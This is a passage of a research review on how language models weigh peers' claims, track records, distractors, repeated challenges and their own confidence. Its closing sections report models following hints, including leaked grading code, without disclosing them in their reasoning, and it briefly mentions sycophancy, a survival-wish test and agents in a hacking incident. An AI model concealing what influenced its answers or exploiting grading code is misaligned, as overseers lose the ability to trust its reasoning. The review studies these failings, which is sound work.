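When an outsider gave the right answer, the model became more likely to choose its own group's wrong one. That would make sense only if outsiders did worse than chance, and the prompt gave no reason to think so. Labels may affect models more when they differ, since in both cases where the ally came from a different group than the majority, conformity shifted further toward the model's own group.

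Claims about safety had an even larger effect. When the prompt described both the model and the wrong majority as safety-aligned or safety-audited, conformity was 23.5%. Adding a correct ally without that status raised conformity to 35.8%. A safety audit isn't evidence that an agent can answer physics questions, though a model might reasonably take such a label as a sign of a better-made system.

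The main limitation is that the majority was always wrong, so the study can't show whether models also discount correct peers. If they do, labelling every peer an outsider would prevent models from switching to correct answers as well as wrong ones.

Absolute conformity rates also depend heavily on the setup. Qwen2.5-7B gave up nearly all its correct answers in the experiments by Qu and colleagues, but in this study every model except Llama-3.2-3B conformed at most 16.9% of the time when peers had no labels. The instruction "Be precise and confident in your judgments" in the system prompt may explain part of the difference. The main results come from models that had to answer immediately, and most of the group effects shrank when models reasoned first.

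There is some sign of similar behaviour outside scripted tests. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an investigation into July's Hugging Face hacking incident. According to Soffer and colleagues, the investigation described agents that called themselves "the swarm" and were under strong pressure to conform.

### Peers with a good or bad record

Earlier work let models see how their peers had answered other questions, which is more useful than a label. In *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, Weng, Chen and Wang (2025) built BenchForm, a benchmark of 3,299 multiple-choice questions on reasoning and language. A model answered after six peers had all given the same answer.

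In some tests the model saw only the current question. In the "trust" test, the peers answered several earlier questions correctly and then gave a wrong answer. In the "doubt" test, they answered the earlier questions wrongly and then gave the right answer. The table shows how often each model got a question wrong after answering it correctly on its own.

| Model | Peers wrong, no earlier questions | Peers wrong after a perfect record | Peers right after a record of errors |
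|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 24.4% | 37.9% | 26.6% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 10.0% | 15.3% | 43.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14.7% | 44.4% | 69.9% |
| Qwen2 72B | 28.9% | 30.5% | 30.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 39.7% | 28.4% | 66.1% |

It is sensible to give weight to a peer with a perfect record and to be somewhat suspicious of one that has always been wrong. A better test than independence is therefore whether the models responded in proportion to the evidence. Weng and colleagues instead treat all of these errors as failures of independence.

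A reader who starts out treating every value of a peer's reliability from 0 to 1 as equally likely should estimate it at 6/7 after the peer gets five out of five answers right. On a four-option question, the peer's next answer should multiply the odds of the option it names by 3 × 6 = 18. After five wrong answers out of five, the estimate should be 1/7, and the peer's next answer should only halve the odds of the option it names. A perfect record should therefore have had a much larger effect than a record of errors.

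The models didn't respond like this. When the peers had a perfect record, Gemma 2 27B and three smaller models were less likely to follow a wrong answer. The models made many mistakes when the peers had a record of errors, even though all six peers now supported the answer the model had chosen alone. Llama 3.1 8B lost 91.2% of its correct answers in that condition.

Distrust may not fully explain those mistakes. Nobody told the models which of the earlier answers were right, so a model had to notice the errors itself before it could distrust its peers for them. A model that didn't notice them might have continued the pattern of wrong answers in its context.

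BenchForm also tested correct peers with no track record, so we can estimate how well models told right answers from wrong ones. Qwen2 7B corrected 98.7% of its errors when its peers were right, but gave up 95.3% of its correct answers when its peers were wrong. That gives a d′, a measure of how well it told the two apart, of about 0.55. The figures for Llama 3.1 405B were 29.0% and 10.0%, for a d′ of about 0.73. The larger model followed its peers much less often, but was only slightly better at telling when they were right.

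A later benchmark, KAIROS, combined peer pressure with rapport from past interactions. Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) report in *Epistemic Context Learning* that models tested on KAIROS struggled to resist pressure and to tell reliable peers from misleading ones, even with an established history of interactions. Song also led the work on KAIROS.

### Measures of trust that disagree

*Building and Measuring Trust Between Large Language Models* (Buyl, Fettach and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model's answer about whom it trusts predicts how it behaves. The study used GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek-V3, and paired each model only with another instance of itself.

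The researchers tried to build trust through a short friendly conversation, a prewritten one, or a system prompt describing an existing relationship, such as a long collaboration. They then measured trust in three ways. They asked the model about it directly, using a questionnaire designed for human couples, with questions such as whether it had found its partner dependable. In investment games, the model decided how much money to entrust to its partner. In a persuasion test, the partner argued against the model's usual answer to a contentious question, or its view of which of two politicians had done more good. The researchers recorded whether the model changed its answer.

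Methods of building trust that worked best on one measure often did badly on another. A friendly conversation combined with a trusting system prompt made models easiest to persuade but worked worst in the investment games. Across versions of these methods, correlations between the three kinds of measure ranged from low to strongly negative, while measures of the same kind agreed well. In the version published in 2026, Buyl and colleagues reach the same conclusion and recommend measuring trust through behaviour in the relevant setting.

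Buyl and colleagues suspect that the questionnaire mostly measures sycophancy. The partner itself asks the questions, so a sycophantic model will answer that the partner is dependable. In the investment games, by contrast, the model can lose money, and DeepSeek invested less after a friendly conversation when the stakes were high.

Part of the disagreement probably comes from the scoring. The researchers measured how far each method raised trust above its level in a new conversation, and some models' scores had little room to rise. In games with small budgets, the three models' starting scores were already 58% to 79% of the maximum. A questionnaire about a long relationship is also poorly suited to a model that has exchanged three messages with its partner.

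The persuasion result is the most relevant to how models weigh claims. Every method made the models easier to persuade, although the arguments stayed the same. Friendly small talk isn't evidence that a partner is right about whether the moon has an atmosphere, so the models seem to have based their trust on the relationship. However, the comparison conversation had no earlier messages, and any earlier text might change some answers, as irrelevant paragraphs did in the tests by Fouilhé and colleagues. Many of the questions also had no agreed answer, so the test can't show how often persuasion did harm.

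Knowing only that the partner was an AI did little to increase trust, which seems at odds with the experiments by Soffer and colleagues, where AI majorities had extra influence. The two results may be compatible, because in those experiments the model was told that it was an AI like its peers, and those peers were contrasted with humans.

### Training models to use a track record

Zhou and colleagues propose a method, Epistemic Context Learning, that makes a model assess its peers' past answers before it sees their current ones. They developed it after finding that ordinary training doesn't teach this.

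They first trained models with 3 billion parameters on maths and coding questions, rewarding only correct final answers. Each prompt showed two peers' answers to five earlier questions, with one peer always right and the other always wrong, and then their answers to a new question. They then tested the models with the peers' roles swapped on the new question, so that the peer with the perfect record was now wrong. A model that relied on the record should have done much worse. But when the peers showed their reasoning on maths problems, Qwen 2.5-3B's accuracy fell only from 86.5% to 81.1%, so it had been judging the current answers and mostly ignoring the record.

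That isn't necessarily a fault, since a model that can check an argument has less need to know who made it. But the models couldn't always check the arguments. When both peers gave wrong answers, Qwen's accuracy fell to 48.7%.

Epistemic Context Learning divides the task into two stages. In the first, the model reads only the earlier questions and answers and identifies the most reliable peer. In the second, it is given the new question, the peers' answers to it, and its own first-stage assessment, but not the earlier questions and answers. Training rewards the model separately for identifying the right peer and for answering the question correctly.

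Separating the stages prevents the model from guessing the reliable peer from the current answers. When a model saw everything at once and received both rewards, it learned this shortcut, so it still had little incentive to study the record. Its accuracy on maths problems fell from 73.0% to 62.2%.

The main tests used four peers. In the adversarial version, one model wrote all four peers' answers, three of them deliberately wrong, so writing style gave few clues about which were wrong. The next table shows accuracy on MMLU-Pro when the peers gave answers without reasoning. The researchers trained the two small Qwen models and only prompted the others to work in two stages.

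| Model | No track record | With track record | Track record, peers' roles swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 70.0% | 82.2% | 63.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.1% | 83.3% | 62.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 83.3% | 87.8% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 84.4% | 87.8% | 78.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84.4% | 97.8% | 66.7% |

All five models did better than the baseline with an accurate track record and worse with a misleading one, so they were using it. Gemini 3 Flash gained 13.4 points when the trusted peer was right and lost 17.7 when the roles were swapped, so it would benefit overall as long as the roles were swapped on no more than about 43% of questions. GPT-5-mini gained and lost less, perhaps because it relied more on its own view of the answer.

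The sizes of these gains are uncertain because the MMLU-Pro test had only 90 questions and the GPQA test had 40. GPT-5-mini's gain in the table amounts to three questions. The training also had mixed effects. Without it, Qwen3-4B scored 84.4% in the same two-stage test, slightly more than with it, while Qwen3-8B scored only 70.0%.

The track record had no answer key, so the model had to work out which earlier answers were right. This is easiest when the model can solve the questions itself and so has the least need for a peer's help. Qwen3-4B found the reliable peer 96.7% of the time on MMLU-Pro but only 52.5% of the time on GPQA, where Qwen3-8B found it 40.0% of the time. Guessing would give 25%. A system that recorded verified results, as BaRe-Mem does, would avoid this problem.

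The adversarial peers were also much simpler than real ones, since one was always right and the others always wrong. A real peer may be excellent at chemistry and poor at law, and five questions on mixed subjects would give little evidence of its ability in either. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a trusted peer may later fail or come under an attacker's control.

In a more natural version of the test, Gemini 3 Flash was the strong peer, alongside three small models. The method often helped weaker models but gave Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro little benefit. On GPQA, Gemini 3 Flash fell from 92.5% to 85.0% when the peers gave only their answers, though that is a difference of three questions. The researchers suggest that the strong peer had no knowledge that these two models lacked. Because the strong peer was a copy of Gemini 3 Flash, that model could correctly identify it as the most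 reliable peer and still not improve.

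## Whether longer reasoning improves the judgement of outside claims

A model that writes out its reasoning can check a claim before accepting it, for example by redoing a calculation, rereading a log, or noticing that a suggested answer contradicts other information it has. But the reasoning can also lead it to accept a bad claim or reject a good one. In the visual puzzles described earlier, models often invented evidence for wrong beliefs.

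### The same test with reasoning on and off

Researchers can test which effect is stronger by giving a model the same claims with reasoning on and off. Five experiments have done something like this.

| Experiment | Measure | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soffer and colleagues, 12 open models | Adopted the wrong answer of seven unlabelled peers | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| Yang and colleagues, Qwen3.8-27B | Rejected a stale summary of a log | 74% | 95% |
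| Tsui, Qwen3-14B | Corrected an error placed in its own reply | 11.7% | 84.3% |
| Ballon and colleagues, several pairs of models | Answered correctly after the first fifth of a weaker model's wrong reasoning (GPQA Diamond) | 20.8–34.1% | 42.9–68.1% |
| Pradhan and Goley, mostly frontier models | Credited impossible statistics almost as much as valid ones | Yes | Yes |

In the conformity test, reasoning also removed most of the effects of group labels. With reasoning on, models followed a wrong majority from their own group 8.1% of the time and one from another group 5.6% of the time. Neither rate differed significantly from the 6.7% for unlabelled peers, although the arbitrary colour labels still had small effects. Part of this change occurred because models conformed less overall, which left less conformity for labels to alter. In log-odds, reasoning shrank the reduction in conformity towards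 another group, from 0.62 to 0.19, much more than it shrank the increase towards the model's own group, from about 0.27 to 0.20.

The peers in that test were always wrong, so reasoning may only have made the models more reluctant to follow anyone. The log test is more informative because it included both correct and stale summaries. When Yang and colleagues added a correct summary to the log, Qwen3.8-27B named the user's current projects correctly every time, with or without reasoning. When the summary was stale, the model was right 42% of the time without reasoning and 83% with it.

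Writing out reasoning seems to matter more than having been trained to reason. Yang and colleagues built single-pass decision models, which can't write out any reasoning, from a base version of Qwen3.5 and from a version trained to think before answering. The two versions performed almost the same on real decision tasks, scoring 87.2% and 87.4% at 4 billion parameters and 90.1% each at 9 billion.

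The source-evaluation test is the exception in the table. With reasoning on, all six models showed the weakness, including the Claude 4.5 models and Qwen3 32B. Pradhan and Goley also compared results with reasoning on and off, and concluded that the weakness is present before reasoning begins and that reasoning doesn't correct it.

### When a model recomputes the claim

Most of these results suggest that reasoning helps when a model can work out the answer for itself. The log contains enough information to identify the current projects, and a maths problem contains enough to find an error in its solution. But a model can't use reasoning to derive a fact it has to remember, such as the latitude of Ban Pa Sak. On questions about such facts, the reasoning model o1-preview abandoned its hidden answers about as often as the models without long reasoning.

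However, the impossible confidence interval doesn't fit this pattern. Checking it takes one line of arithmetic, which Opus 4.5 did easily when it saw the claim alone, so being able to recompute a claim is apparently not enough.

A better explanation may be that reasoning helps when the task forces the model to recompute the claim. Qwen has to trace the updates to say which projects a user belongs to, and this exposes a stale summary. But a model can estimate customer retention from four sources by weighing them against one another, without checking any of their intervals.

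Probes of the internal states of two open models, Qwen3 32B and OLMo 3.1, support this explanation. Pradhan and Goley trained the probes to tell valid statistics from impossible ones in one scenario and tested them in another. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the probes scored 0.87 and 0.88 when the models read the claim alone, but only 0.52 and 0.56 when the claim appeared in the chat. The scores were still near chance after the models had written their reasoning.

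Checking the interval had some effect. Sonnet 4.5 questioned it in 29% of the retention chats and endorsed the analyst in only about half of those. The main problem in this easier scenario was that the model rarely checked. In the advertising scenario, where the flaw is hard to see, it questioned the statistics in 2% of chats and nearly always endorsed the analyst anyway.

### Distracting text

Models often have to complete a task despite irrelevant text that nobody has asked them to judge. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, added such text to 11 benchmarks covering document search, reasoning, tool use and alignment. They tested seven reasoning models on each question under four conditions: alone, with an unrelated document, with an unrelated chat history, and with a passage that another model wrote to resemble the question without helping to answer it.

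The look-alike passages lowered average scores the most in all seven models, by 38% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 81% for R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Unrelated documents lowered average scores by 8% to 64%.

The largest figures depend on Lee and colleagues' unusual choice of the harmonic mean, which gives great weight to the lowest scores. The Llama model's score on one tool-use benchmark, for example, fell from 10.2% to 0.8%. By the ordinary average of the same 11 scores, the losses are still large, at about 45% for the Llama model and 29% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

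Scores on individual benchmarks are another way to test whether recomputing protects a model. AIME 2025 problems can be solved without documents, while MuSiQue questions require combining facts from several.

| Model | AIME 2025, alone | AIME 2025, look-alike passage | MuSiQue, alone | MuSiQue, look-alike passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.7% | 83.2% | 87.3% | 37.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 93.0% | 90.0% | 85.0% | 64.3% |
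| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 56.0% | 45.2% | 75.0% | 22.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 76.0% | 41.4% | 80.0% | 67.2% |

Three of these models lost much more on MuSiQue, where the passage competed with the real sources, than on AIME. DeepSeek-R1 lost more on AIME, where its score fell by nearly half. Irrelevant text can make a model fail even on problems it can solve from the question alone.

Lee and colleagues also report that more computation lowers accuracy. As the distracting text became more similar to the question, models reasoned at greater length and answered less accurately. Longer distractors did not lead to longer reasoning, so the increase was not just a response to longer input. But the researchers did not directly vary how long the models reasoned. A confusing passage could cause both the long reasoning and the errors, in which case cutting the reasoning short might lower accuracy further. They also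 tested no model with reasoning off, so the drop in accuracy doesn't show that reasoning makes models more distractible.

The paper's claim that random text can make models misaligned is also weaker than it sounds. It cites scores on BBQ, a test of social bias, which fell from 94.0% to 60.5% in Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 93.0% to 33.7% in DeepSeek-R1, but those drops came from the look-alike passages. With unrelated documents, the two models scored 90.0% and 87.0%. Better evidence comes from a test that asks about a model's wish to survive, where an unrelated chat history lowered Gemini's score from 84.4% to 53.7%.

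Telling models how to use a large context helped little, so Lee and colleagues tried training. They gave three open models questions with distractors and, in some cases, a helpful hint. Their reinforcement learning method, Rationale-Aware Reward (RARE), rewards the model for answering correctly and for quoting or paraphrasing the helpful text in its reasoning.

With look-alike passages, reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers raised Qwen3-4B's average score from 24.6% to 31.5%, while RARE raised it to 33.4%. Qwen3-30B-A3B's score rose from 41.6% to 42.3% with the first method and 44.4% with RARE, so RARE's advantage was only about two points for each model. The most impressive result reported for RARE, a 55% improvement in Qwen3-4B with unrelated documents, seems to be a mistake, because the 11 scores listed for it imply an improvement of about 25%. Fine-tuning the two Qwen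 models on example answers lowered their scores considerably.

### Repeated challenges

Distractors at least contain some text to assess. A user who keeps objecting may offer nothing at all, and a model that reasons well should see that its answer still stands. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, tested this on nine reasoning models with MT-Consistency, a set of four-option factual questions. After each correct answer, the model faced eight challenges in random order:

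- "Are you sure?"
- a plain statement of disagreement
- a suggestion that a particular wrong answer was right
- a complaint that the user felt misled
- an insult
- a claim to be an expert
- a claim that most people disagreed
- a message that "agreed" with an answer the model had not given

Most of the models rarely changed their answers when challenged. gpt-oss-120b kept its answer through all eight challenges on 95% of the questions, and GPT-5.1 on 94%. DeepSeek-R1 did so on 60% and Claude 4.5 on 48%. In about half of the cases where Claude 4.5 abandoned a correct answer, it later returned to that answer and kept it.

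Claude 4.5 was particularly sensitive to the claim that most people disagreed, while the GPT models were more sensitive to complaints and insults. Claiming to be an expert was the least effective challenge for most models. Li and colleagues report that suggesting a specific wrong answer was the most or second most effective challenge for every model.

Their counts seem to conflict with that last result. They attribute 9 of Qwen-3's failures to the suggested answer and 48 to the two plainest challenges, "Are you sure?" and the statement of disagreement. Grok-4.1 does fit the result, with 44 failures after the suggestion and 8 after the plain challenges. Across all nine models, the two plain challenges caused an average of 169 failures each, and the suggestion caused 155. Asking again may be enough to make some reasoning models change their answers, but some of these changes could be random,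 since there was no control that repeated the question neutrally.

Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning gives real but incomplete protection, because eight of the nine reasoning models were significantly more consistent than GPT-4o. The comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning, since GPT-4o is older and differs in many other ways. Claude 4.5 was no more consistent than GPT-4o, although it initially answered far more questions correctly. Every challenge was also wrong, so the test rewards models that never change their answers.

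### Confidence after longer reasoning

By the Bayesian standard, a model also has to estimate accurately how likely its own answer is to be right. In the repeated-challenge test, confidence was barely correlated with correctness (0.07). Li and colleagues added the model's confidence to the conversation, a method that had made ordinary models more consistent. It didn't help the reasoning models, and random confidence values worked better than the real ones.

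Other studies disagree about whether reasoning improves the calibration of models' confidence. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with related models that don't reason at length. Across six sets of questions, the reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of 36 comparisons. Yoon and colleagues also stopped the reasoning at different points and asked for an answer and a confidence level. The reasoning models' calibration improved steadily as the chain of thought went on, but the other models showed no such trend.

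The study attributes the improvement to habits such as trying alternatives and going back over earlier steps. Removing these habits from the chain of thought made calibration worse, and showing ordinary models examples of them improved calibration. However, the scores listed for Qwen3 with thinking on are identical to those of another model, QwQ, so at least one set must be wrong. This matters because Qwen3 was the only model the study tested with thinking on and off using the same weights.

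*Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) found that the effect depends on the questions. Both studies tested Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a version of Qwen2.5-32B trained on reasoning generated by DeepSeek-R1. The table lists the ordinary model's results first, then the reasoning model's.

| Questions | Accuracy | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
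| TriviaQA, general knowledge (Yoon and colleagues) | 71.8% → 72.7% | 0.129 → 0.042 | 0.769 → 0.782 |
| AIME, competition maths (Zeng and colleagues) | 9.7% → 65.7% | 0.752 → 0.240 | 0.695 → 0.813 |
| GPQA Diamond, hard science (Zeng and colleagues) | 39.4% → 62.6% | 0.411 → 0.217 | 0.603 → 0.798 |
| FreshQA, changing facts (Zeng and colleagues) | 35.2% → 36.3% | 0.438 → 0.483 | 0.732 → 0.769 |
| SimpleQA, obscure facts (Zeng and colleagues) | 5.3% → 7.3% | 0.623 → 0.702 | 0.615 → 0.611 |

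To calculate the calibration error, the researchers group answers by stated confidence and measure the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group. They then average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. If a model is right on 70% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence, the gap for that group is 0.20. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

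Reasoning made this model much better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones in maths and science, but hardly better on the three sets of factual questions. With outside claims, too, reasoning helps most when the model can work out the answer.

The calibration results also conflict less than they seem to, because a model can look well calibrated on easy questions without ever reporting low confidence. Yoon and colleagues found that the reasoning model rarely gave a confidence below 55%. This does little harm to its calibration on TriviaQA, where it is right 73% of the time. But if it also rarely goes below 55% on SimpleQA, where it is right 7% of the time, its calibration error there can't be much below 0.48.

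Reasoning models also seem less likely to decline questions they can't answer. On the two sets of factual questions used by Zeng and colleagues, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct declined to answer 2,492 times and the reasoning model 76 times, although their accuracy was nearly the same. DeepSeek-V3 declined 480 times and DeepSeek-R1 81 times. The calibration scores cover only attempted answers, so they don't count declining, which is the ordinary model's main way of showing doubt. However, DeepSeek-R1 was better calibrated than DeepSeek-V3 on both sets, so the loss of calibration on factual questions may be limited to smaller models.

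*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most pessimistic results. It tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini, which often stated more than 85% confidence in wrong answers. The models became more overconfident when they reasoned for longer, especially on questions they got wrong.

That doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that calibration improves as the chain of thought unfolds, because the two studies measured different things. Yoon and colleagues followed single chains of thought and scored all the answers, while Mei and colleagues compared low, medium and high settings for reasoning effort. Looking only at wrong answers can also mislead. If more reasoning fixes the errors a model was unsure of, the remaining errors will be the confident ones, even if its confidence in any given wrong answer hasn't changed.

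Mei and colleagues also had models review their first chain of thought for flaws and then give a new confidence level. In one example, the review lowered a model's confidence in its guess of an artwork's year from 75% to 20%. Such reviews improved calibration in o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 but worsened it in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. All the models in these three studies are now old, and none of the studies tested whether better-calibrated confidence helps a model weigh an outside claim.

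### Whether the reasoning shows what the model trusted

If a chain of thought showed which sources had influenced an answer, a reader could catch misplaced trust that the model missed. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested this by giving models hints, and found that the models often used them without saying so. Anthropic later wrote that such tests had become less useful because newer Claude models hardly followed hints.

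Tests from July 2026 covered thirty models, including recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models. They used six kinds of hint, each pointing to an option that the model hadn't chosen without the hint. Every model followed some wrong hints. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never switched to an answer because the user favoured it, but it often switched to one that appeared in leaked grading code. When a black square marked the right option in the prompt's earlier examples but a wrong option in the test question, it chose the marked option 24% of the time.

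The models followed correct hints more often than wrong ones, but this isn't necessarily a sign of good judgement. Following a correct hint only counted when the model's first answer was wrong, and the model was probably less sure of those answers. It might also have found the right answer on a second try without the hint.

All thirty models disclosed their use of wrong hints more often than their use of correct ones. The median gap was 34 percentage points, or 19 excluding questions that a model sometimes answered correctly without a hint. The gap may not reflect dishonesty, since a correct hint can lead a model to a sound argument that no longer depends on the hint. The disclosure rates also depend on which model judges them, as Claude 3 Opus found much less disclosure than Claude Opus 4.8 did in the same transcripts.

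For the newest Claude models and all the GPT and Gemini models, outsiders can read only a summary of the reasoning. The GPT-5.6 models were among those that followed wrong hints most often, and their summaries rarely mentioned the hints. The full reasoning may not have mentioned them either, or the summaries may have left them out.

*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) examines whether models correctly describe how much they know. Models received 200 factual questions together with false claims, under conditions similar to those in the earlier study of conflicting documents. In one condition, the model had already stated its own answer, and in another, the prompt told it to use its own knowledge. On 71 occasions, a model gave opposite answers to the same question in these two conditions.

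The reasoning behind these opposite decisions was very similar. On a scale where 1 is identical in meaning, the paired explanations had an average similarity of 0.784, compared with 0.817 when the model made the same decision twice and 0.140 for explanations of unrelated questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, listed the same facts about the Japanese astronomer Tsutomu Seki both times, but only once accepted the false claim that he was a politician. GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning clearly changed with its decision. It cited specific facts when it had already stated an answer and admitted uncertainty when the prompt told it to use its own knowledge.

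Jeripity Venkata concludes that the argument in a chain of thought does not show what caused a decision. This conclusion is stronger than the method supports. Before comparing the explanations, the researcher removed phrases such as "the document says" and "based on my knowledge", which were the most likely to show what the model relied on. The instructions also differed between the two conditions, so a model could accurately report the same facts in both and still have a good reason to decide differently.

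The paper recommends reading the model's stated confidence instead. On obscure facts, models that had known the answer beforehand reported higher confidence, but the correlation was only 0.134, which explains about 2% of the variation and is far too weak to show whether a model knew a particular fact.

Turning thinking on made little difference to the visible explanations. The hidden reasoning changed somewhat more between opposite decisions than the visible explanations, mainly in Gemini 2.5 Flash, though the comparison included few examples. Jeripity Venkata also cites larger tests by Yüksel and colleagues on twelve reasoning models, which acknowledged an influential hint 87.5% of the time in their thinking but only 28.6% of the time in their visible answers. If that difference holds for newer models, readers who see only the answer will usually not learn that a hint influenced it.
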